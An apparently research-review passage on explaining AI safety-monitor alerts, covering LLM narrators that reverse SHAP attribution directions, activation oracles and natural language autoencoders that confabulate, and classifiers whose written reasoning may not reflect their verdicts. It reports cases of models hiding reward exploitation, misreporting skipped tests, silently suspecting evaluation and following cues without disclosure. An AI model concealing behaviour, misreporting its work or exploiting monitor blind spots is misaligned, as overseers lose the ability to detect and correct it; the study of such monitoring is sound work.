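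In 86% of the errors, the narration presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models misreported 51% to 59% of all favourable features this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreported 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the result a plausible falsehood. In the German data, for instance, a credit history labelled "critical", the lack of a checking account and the lack of known savings each counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described any of these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

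### Why models reverse directions

Some of the reversals happened because the attribution contradicted the language model's priors. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a sensible generalisation about employees, but it misdescribes how this prediction model used work experience.

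An earlier experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supports this explanation. They flipped the sign of every SHAP value before giving the table to the narrator, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chance of an award. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still reported the original direction for 15% to 31% of the features, even though the table showed the opposite. With unaltered tables, the same models got fewer than 4% of directions wrong. The flipped tables were deliberately absurd, so the error rate is probably lower when an attribution is only mildly surprising.

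The other cause was that the evidence sometimes didn't support the decision at all. In a third of the Portuguese school cases, all three top features pointed towards passing. Those pupils probably got remedial classes because the threshold was low, at a 10% predicted chance of failing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B had to explain the decision anyway, and they described good records as bad. They wrote "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to pupils who had never failed a class. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini went further and altered the facts. It wrote to employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

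A false alarm from a safety monitor puts the narrator in a similar position. The largest attributions may be unrelated to misconduct, or may even suggest innocence, but the narrator still has to explain the flag. The hand-scored narration contains the kind of reversal one would expect, presenting five test runs as a sign of guilt although they had lowered the score.

This is only a parallel, because the data concerned credit, jobs and education, the features had plain names such as loan length, and the narrators were writing to applicants rather than reviewers. No published study appears to have measured sign accuracy on AI safety alerts. The nearest case in a security setting is *eX-NIDS* (2025), where GPT-4 and Llama 3 explained, without any attributions, why a detector had flagged network traffic. Some explanations cited feature values that differed from those in the prompt or weren't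 in it, and Llama 3 referred to the given features correctly only about 80% of the time.

If the parallel holds, the reversals would do most damage where a monitor is faulty. A monitor that reacts to a fictional fraudster produces attributions that look wrong, and models tend to "correct" these. The explanation would then make the monitor look sound, and the engineers would lose the clue they needed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives an example from lending. A prediction model put the risk of default at 94% for an applicant who wanted to borrow a full year's income, and the size of the loan had by far the largest attribution. The narrator, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, did not mention the loan's size. It attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and plan to start a venture. Of these four, only housing had raised the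 predicted risk, and the others had lowered it. The text was still fluent and correctly called the risk high. This single case does not show how often such failures happen.

The errors are also concentrated in certain groups. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini stated the direction of the top feature correctly for only 37% of women but 70% of men. Young employees were also more likely to have short experience. When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled them as older, accuracy hardly changed, so the model wasn't reacting to the label itself. Narrations of alerts could fail unevenly too. If a language model associates security tools with suspicious behaviour, its narrations might be wrong about nearly every flag on agents that do security work and right about most others, and a good average accuracy would hide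 this.

How much of this applies to a current system depends largely on which model writes the narrations. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any in the table, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already made almost no errors on direction. But GPT-4o mini costs 4% as much as Sonnet 4.6 per word of output, which gives a company with millions of flags to explain a good reason to choose a small model. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) shows that automatic critics can also send faulty narrations back for correction.

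### Coverage in a clinical system

A medical system looks more encouraging at first. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predicted which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital, and had a 14-billion-parameter language model explain the predictions. Ordinary code first wrote out the main features with their values and directions, so that the language model had less to get wrong. The model also received the patient's notes and published clinical thresholds.

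Across 30 regenerations from the same patient data, the narrations mentioned features that carried 94.2% of the attribution mass. Attribution mass is the sum of the absolute SHAP values, so a feature with a value of −0.8 counts as much as one with +0.8. In the agent-log table, the total is 6.7, and a narration that named only the fraud-related phrases would cover 84% of it.

Coverage, however, requires only that a feature be mentioned. A stricter measure, which requires the right name, value and direction together, averaged 72%. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared each narration with a freshly sampled set of SHAP values that differed slightly from the set the narrator had used. They also report that the model kept adding outside information despite explicit rules against this. A smaller model sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving two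 heart drugs when the data showed otherwise.

A language model acting as judge gave the narrations an average rating of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. Nearly all of the difference came from plausibility, usefulness and how well the text helped a reader make sense of the case. The two scored about the same on faithfulness, at 0.76 and 0.75. No clinicians took part in the evaluation.

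It is also harder to reach 94% coverage with a probe. Some of NEURON's inputs were long lists of numbers that encode how medical concepts relate, and the individual numbers have no readable meaning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left these inputs out of the coverage calculation, which was reasonable because a narrator couldn't have described them. A probe that reads activations has only inputs of this kind. To give a narrator a usable table, engineers would have to attribute the probe's score to passages of the transcript or translate the activations into named features.

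Even when the features have names, the language model usually receives a shortened table. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the prompt included only the top four features, which carried 72% of the attribution mass on average, so the model wrote its explanations without the remaining 28%.

### When the attribution misstates the cause

A narration's sign accuracy is measured against the SHAP table, which is assumed to be correct. But the table depends on which ordinary cases the engineers choose for comparison. For example, the average run used in the agent-log table meets one fraud-related phrase, while the average run of agents that work on payment security meets seven. If the engineers switch to the second average, the SHAP value of those phrases drops from 5.6 to 0.8, although the monitor, the run being explained and its score of 0.93 stay the same. Both tables are correct for the comparison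 they use, but a narration that uses the word "because" rarely includes that comparison.

Different attribution methods can also give different results. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to slightly altered copies of the case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. Overlapping features cause another problem. In the same lending data, the lender's credit grade already reflected whether an applicant had defaulted before. The grade got a large attribution and the past default almost none, so a narration could match the table perfectly and still leave out the default that helped produce the grade.

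The most direct test for language models is in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* by Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features. Most of these features are zero for any given input, and many have a meaning a person can recognise. They trained two probes on the features, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed SHAP values for both. Then they changed individual features inside GPT-2 Small, the language model, and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

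SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered. Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the measured effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, respectively, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Those figures use SHAP values averaged over 2,000 reviews, which makes the result on direction less damaging than it looks. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the average review and the baseline review. Both averages come from random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. An alert concerns one transcript, so SHAP values for single reviews are the closer comparison. They did better on direction but were still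 weak, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among the features active in each review.

The test also measured the language model's own behaviour rather than the probe's score. SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so they correctly identify which features raised the score relative to the baseline. But Xie and Al-Moubayed found that the features that move a probe's score need not move the language model's behaviour in the same direction. This hardly matters to an engineer who is debugging the monitor. A reviewer, however, wants to know what the agent was doing, and a narration could report every SHAP value correctly and still mislead the reviewer about that. The test used GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, so the size of the mismatch in a modern agent is unknown.

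SHAP was also much worse at detecting absences. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a changed feature had a higher SHAP value than an unrelated one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, this happened 52% of the time, barely better than chance. An attribution table may therefore be a poor guide to alerts about omissions, such as a report that doesn't mention two skipped tests.

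## Describing a model's activations in words

SHAP can measure how much each entry of an activation vector raised a probe's score, but a list of thousands of unnamed entries is useless to a reviewer. A verbalizer instead describes the vector h in sentences. In the payment case, an engineer could run one on the tokens where the deception probe's score peaked. If the sentences were about a man posing as a bank employee, the engineer would suspect probe A, but if they were about concealing unfinished work, probe B would be more likely.

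A description of the model's activations in words would explain the monitor's alert if it were accurate. There are two main kinds of verbalizers, which differ in how they learn to write these descriptions.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. It usually starts as a copy of that model, called the target. Engineers run the target on some text and save its activation vectors. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token per saved vector, and the software adds each vector to the oracle's early-layer activations at its placeholder's position. An ordinary question follows, such as "What is the secret word?", and the oracle answers in words.

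Anthropic trained its oracles on questions with known answers. Some were about instructions in the target's prompt, such as to act like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its tone was positive. For a third kind, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The oracles then did well on tasks outside their training, such as finding a secret word that engineers had fine-tuned a model to hint at but never state. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, although they had trained only on activations from the model before fine-tuning.

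Anthropic also warned that oracles may be "too expressive". A target model might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle practiced at guessing demographics could combine those facts itself and answer "Irish". A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum. An oracle that receives activations from the payment transcript could likewise detect the skipped tests and cheerful report, and infer a cover-up that the agent never represented. Asking "Is the agent hiding something?" would make this inference more likely.

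### Natural language autoencoders

Questions with known answers are scarce, because nobody knows in general what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, trained a verbalizer without them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector R(z) without seeing h. Training tries to make the average of this error small:

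error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and shifts towards the ones that gave smaller errors. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

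A low error does not require readable English. The readability comes mostly from an earlier training stage, in which both models learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was prompted to name the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what that model must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore first learned to describe a model's thinking from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

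### Why a false detail can cost nothing

Suppose a toy activation is h = (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer describes it as "an email about bank fraud", and the reconstructor turns that description into (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Suppose the verbalizer then adds "from a man called Peter", though no Peter appears anywhere in the text. If the added name doesn't change the reconstruction, the error stays at 0.08 and training does nothing to discourage the false detail. If the name happens to shift the reconstruction to about (0.71, 0.71), the error drops to about 0.02 and training rewards the verbalizer for adding it.

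Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether false details help the reconstructor by deleting single claims from explanations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones, so some false details seem to help. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

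*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general limit, that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the activation correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "repaired" and "skipped" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activation. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in philosophical terms, arguing that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

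Such codes do arise in small artificial settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), all five standard training runs on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Most of that reliance disappeared when an independently trained reconstructor read the same texts. Anthropic's own autoencoders seem less prone to this problem. Paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

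Even if the text contains no codes, it can score well on reconstruction and still omit the part of h that a probe uses. The reconstruction error sums over thousands of directions in activation space, and the probe uses only one, given by its weights w. A reconstruction that explains a fraction of 0.75 of the variance misses a quarter of it, and a single direction usually holds far less than that.

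### Anthropic's audits and warnings

Despite this, Anthropic has found these tools useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations of activations from well before the reply began repeatedly mentioned Russian, though nothing in the prompt up to that point plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

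Another case is closer to a deception alert. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, which the researchers interpreted as the model registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported the account of the early calculation. A language model asked to explain an alert labeled only "deception" could easily have given a more sinister explanation.

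The most systematic test was an auditing game using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that engineers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools. The gain is large, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time.

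Anthropic also used the explanations to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. In a test of destructive coding, the explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts, while Claude never voiced any. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers made tests more realistic or altered the relevant activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the rate isn't a probability, partly because they counted a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 sampled tokens showed suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing tests. A narrator working from those explanations could have mistaken the subject of a conversation for the model's state of mind.

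The paper advises readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and seek confirmation by other methods. Themes were right more often than names or quotations. For example, when the text was about Korean dynastic records, one explanation cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. All these checks concerned claims about the text, because nobody had correct answers against which to check claims about the model's thinking.

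Describing an activation takes about 500 tokens, which is too expensive to do routinely. But if an alert's score comes from sixteen tokens, describing their activations takes about 8,000 tokens, which a company could afford for the few alerts that reach a person. A more basic problem is that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given sentence, so there is no way to restrict the verbalizer to the part that the probe used.

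### Informative explanations full of unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much a reader can learn from an explanation and how many of its claims the source text supports. They tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanation answered multiple-choice questions about features of the source text, such as its topic, tense or language, and got 79% to 86% right. A second language model compared each claim with the source text and found 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

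Both results can be true because many questions can be answered from the gist alone. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation is clearly about someone's real name, but it gives three different names, all wrong. Two of them, "Gellell" and "Ellzell", resemble the real surname, so they may still have helped the reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations carried more specific information, and readers got better at telling "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". But an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects also rose, and its correlation with reconstruction quality over training was between 0.78 and 0.96. Anthropic had found a roughly flat rate of false claims on its Claude models, so the rise may depend on the model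 or the training details. The rise was at most about 11 percentage points, so most of the unsupported claims were present before reconstruction training started. This suggests that the earlier stage of learning from summaries deserves at least as much scrutiny as reconstruction training.

Part of the problem may be that an ordinary reconstructor outputs a single best guess. If an explanation rules out half of the possible activations but leaves their average unchanged, the verbalizer gets no reward for it. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a text and rewards the verbalizer for narrowing that range.

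| Target model | Correct answers, standard training (%) | Correct answers, Flow-NLA (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The new method is clearly better, and it still leaves most claims without support. (Language models did all the judging, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

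### Unsupported by the text, or false of the activation

The judge compared claims with the source text, so these figures are not the share of claims that are wrong about the activation. A verbalizer is meant to report things that aren't in the text. In Anthropic's case, the judge would have counted "The model thinks the user is Russian" as unsupported, though it was the most useful sentence in the investigation.

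Models fine-tuned to hide a secret word give firmer evidence that some unsupported claims are true. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers, without retraining them, to twelve such models. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. However, a verbalizer might guess the word from hints in the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by describing the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, which should remove much of what comes from the text alone. They recovered the word for most of their models.

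A claim can also match the text but be false of the activation, if the activation never held that detail and the verbalizer guessed it from the gist. A reviewer who checks the verbalizer's sentences against the transcript will catch invented names, but can't establish this way what the agent was representing when the probe's score rose.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested whether the specific claims in an explanation help to reconstruct the activation. Dingeto changed one detail in an explanation, say from "two tests" to "five tests", and ran the reconstructor again. A claim counted as grounded if changing it made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Of 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, about 2% were grounded, with 1.6% under a stricter threshold and 4.2% under a looser one. The explanations as a whole still reconstructed the activations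 well. Their scores held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructions depended on the gist of the explanations.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 8%. Many of the details also seem to be absent from the activation, since probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. Even a better verbalizer should leave those details out.

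A grounded claim can still be false, as the private codes show. Dingeto therefore checks claims with a probe that played no part in training the verbalizer. This works only if a probe can easily read the content, so Dingeto trained the target model to keep chosen content readable. On a very small model, Pythia-160M, a fresh probe then ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. It flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. The probe also remained far more reliable than the reconstruction score when someone deliberately edited explanations to mislead.

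This is the best available answer to confabulation by verbalizers, but it covers only what engineers choose in advance. The claims were about which words had occurred in a passage, so there was an exact answer key. To check a claim like "The agent knew the repair was incomplete", someone would have to collect reliable examples of agents that knew and agents that didn't. The deception probe that raised the alert can't be used to check the claim either, because its output is what the claim is meant to explain.

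### The activation or the text

A reviewer's narrator already has the transcript, so a verbalizer is worth adding only if it supplies something that the transcript doesn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), with questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in a text. A verbalizer that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% correct, and so did the same model when given only the text and the question. For Ministral 8B, reading the text worked better, averaging 68% against the verbalizer's 61%.

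In their next experiment, Li and colleagues trained a target model on facts about invented people and asked a verbalizer to report those facts from the target's activations. The verbalizer got a person's country right 72% of the time when the country fitted the name, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the countries among the people. It had apparently been guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts about invented people and the target had not. When asked to report these facts from the target's activations, the verbalizer was still right up to 45% of the time on a single attribute.

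These verbalizers were small and older than Anthropic's autoencoders, and the experiments with secret words suggest that newer ones do better. The failure is still worrying for alerts, because a language model has strong expectations about what an agent that skips tests intends, and a verbalizer could report those expectations as the agent's thoughts.

Activation oracles have had trouble on safety tasks in particular. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) starts from earlier findings that the oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one of their own oracles activations from a model that was answering a question about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently attributed the answer to the memorability of a brand name, which was irrelevant. Rewording the questions could change the oracles'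 scores by 10%.

Some of the bad results came from how researchers read the answers. On a test of whether a model was giving in to a user's opinion, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Bauer and colleagues instead measured how much probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No", which ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. These probabilities contained a good deal of information about the activations that the one-word answers left out, so an alert that used the oracle would do better to report the relative probability.

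Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles with better training questions, activations from several layers, and text that the target model had written itself. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. They also found an easy way to filter out invented answers, which is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but it left an answer in only 19% of cases. The filter also wouldn't remove a guess that the oracle makes every time, like the countries that fitted the names. Bauer and colleagues report that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that extra training on narrow tasks never made them outperform simple linear probes.

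### When the probe finds something and the words omit it

Denamganaï's experiments come closest to the situation in an alert, because they compare a probe with explanations of the same activations. In the first, a language model read an explanation and had to pick out the true account of a conversation. It did well when the alternatives described other conversations. The explanation helped little when the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two details changed, such as "time-travelling" for "reality-shifting". For Qwen2.5-7B, it closed about 12% of the gap between the score without useful evidence and a perfect score, and for Gemma-3-12B it closed about 25%. Reading the transcript closed at least 92% of the gap.

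In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured option D. Some hints changed the model's answer, and others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so Denamganaï had to run the model again without the hint to tell them apart. A linear probe on the activations could also distinguish them. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and no automated reader of them closed more than 8% of the gap.

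This was a small model answering with a single letter, and a larger verbalizer might have reported the hint. But the arithmetic of reconstruction allows this kind of failure, in which the probe detected a real fact about how the model reached its answer and a description of the same activation left it out. If a company attached that description to the probe's alert, the reviewer might well conclude that the probe was wrong. A description that doesn't mention deception therefore shouldn't count as evidence against a deception probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that some information, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, may be present in the activations in a form that no verbalizer can put into words.

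### Using a verbalizer beside a probe score

For many alerts, reviewers can get the same information more easily by reading the lines that raised the score, since the monitoring software can record which tokens did so. Verbalizers are most reliable about the gist of a passage, which is also what reviewers need least help understanding. In the payment case, the recorded lines would be the fraudster's email, and a verbalizer's remark that the passage concerns bank fraud would add nothing.

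These descriptions are more useful when the score peaks on lines that look harmless, such as the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. An engineer can then run the verbalizer at the layer the probe reads, on the peak tokens and their neighbours, and look for a recurring theme. The theme is a hypothesis about what the probe responded to. The engineer can test it by removing the suspected passage and scoring the transcript again, by searching the training data, or by training a second probe on different examples. This work is worth an afternoon when a monitor keeps raising alerts that nobody understands, but a reviewer with a few minutes per alert doesn't have time for it.

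If the sentence goes to a reviewer, it should appear as a tentative description of the activation, never after the words "The monitor flagged this because". The reviewer can check names, numbers and quotations against the transcript, and the software can drop those that fail. Claims about motive are harder to check. If a verbalizer writes that the agent knew the repair was incomplete, the transcript may not show whether that is true, and the verbalizer's training may never have penalised it for inventing such claims.

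## Safety classifiers that explain their own verdicts

Unlike a probe, a text classifier built from a language model can write out reasons for its verdict. In the payment case, the company could give such a classifier the transcript and a written policy that forbids agents from misreporting test results. The classifier would write a few paragraphs of reasoning and then its verdict, "violation". The reviewer would read this reasoning directly, without a separate narrator.

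A language model computes each token from all the tokens before it. If x is the policy and transcript, r the reasoning and y the verdict, the probability of a particular output is

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

A separate narrator writes after the score is fixed, so it can't affect the score. Here the reasons can affect the verdict, because r appears in the last term. But x appears there too, because the model can still read the transcript when it writes the verdict. Suppose the classifier outputs "violation" with 97% probability whatever its reasoning contains. Then the reasons have no influence, and they explain the verdict only if they happen to match what produced it. If the probability instead drops to 20% when the reasoning concludes that the agent disclosed the skipped tests, the reasons partly determine the verdict.

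### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open safety classifier in two sizes, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model reads the developer's written policy each time it classifies content, so the developer can change a rule without retraining it. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. According to OpenAI, developers can review gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions".

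That use requires faithful reasoning, which the training does not guarantee. The models follow an approach from Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI runs on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, and says this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment. But a model trained this way gets the same reward for a correct verdict whether or not its written reasons produced that verdict.

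The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), is more cautious. In a short section on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on this reasoning, partly to keep it useful for monitoring. The reasoning can therefore contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. In the payment case, the classifier might cite a ban on editing test files that appears nowhere in the company's policy.

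The report gives no rate for such errors, and it doesn't test whether the reasoning determines the verdict. Its hallucination scores come from factual quizzes, a different task. On a strict internal accuracy test, where the model had to apply several policies to each text and get every one right, the larger model scored 46.3%, so it got at least one verdict wrong on more than half of the texts. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 32.5%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%.

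### Planting a cue

Researchers can't look up why a model reached a verdict, so they set up cases where they already know part of the reason. They plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at one answer, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues used such tests in 2023 to show that models can rationalise biased answers. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models also follow hints without acknowledging them.

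Marioriyad and colleagues tested a setup close to a self-explaining classifier. Six models compared two answers to a factual question, or two pieces of creative writing, and returned a choice with a brief reason. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled 2025, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. If the label decided about 30% of the choices, a model that explained its choices fully honestly would have mentioned the date at least that often.

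Qwen3-235B's verdicts shifted by 32 points on the factual questions, and it mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons. On creative writing, its verdicts shifted by 29 points, but it mentioned the date in 5% of its reasons. How honestly a model explains its verdicts on one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to how honestly it does so on another. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found cues that changed verdicts but were not mentioned in the justifications. The models in these experiments are now old. In the newer study, the output format also put the verdict before the reason, so the reason probably came too late to influence the verdict.

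*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models that reason before they answer, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI turned into gpt-oss-safeguard. The questions were ones that people disagree on, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and the cue was information about the user's views. To count, the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the cue, not just mention it.

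Every model disclosed this less often in its reasoning when the cue appeared in a software tool's output than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a summary. A safety classifier that reads an agent's transcript gets most of its evidence in this raw form. More reasoning effort made the gpt-oss models disclose more in every condition, but both gaps remained.

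These results may overstate how much the models concealed. Each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would match the user's view about half the time. Across all models, the answers matched it 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. The cue may not have influenced some of the answers that looked tailored, and in those cases leaving it out of the reasoning concealed nothing.

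The measured rate of faithful reasoning also depends on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%. The study also found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but left them out of their final answers. An alert that shows only a classifier's closing summary may therefore omit an influence disclosed in the full reasoning.

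### Altering the reasoning

A cue test can show that an explanation omits something, but not whether the reasoning affects the answer. To test that, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) began each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer the model had not favoured, and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful if it met two conditions. The planted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The reasoning and the answer also had to agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model explained why it was departing from what came before. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. The pass rate was only 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

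Most failures across the 12 models were inconsistencies, such as dropping the planted argument without comment and continuing to a different answer. Resisting a bad argument is good in a safety classifier, even if doing so silently makes its reasoning harder to follow. Under the paper's strict formal definition, a model also fails if it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The results therefore do not imply that about 70% of gpt-oss's reasoning has no effect on its answers.

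The pass rate averaged 24% for writing code and 70% for answering legal questions, which is more like applying a policy. On the legal questions, gpt-oss-20b passed 59% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 40%.

Training also seems to matter. Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The pass rate fell from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. They suggest that current rewards depend mainly on correct final answers and tidy formatting, and not on whether the reasoning fits the answer. OpenAI's reward for matching experts' judgments has a similar emphasis, but the experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

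### Predicting other verdicts

The most favourable results come from the prediction test that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes. An observer sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

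If an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other language models served as the observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all the observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

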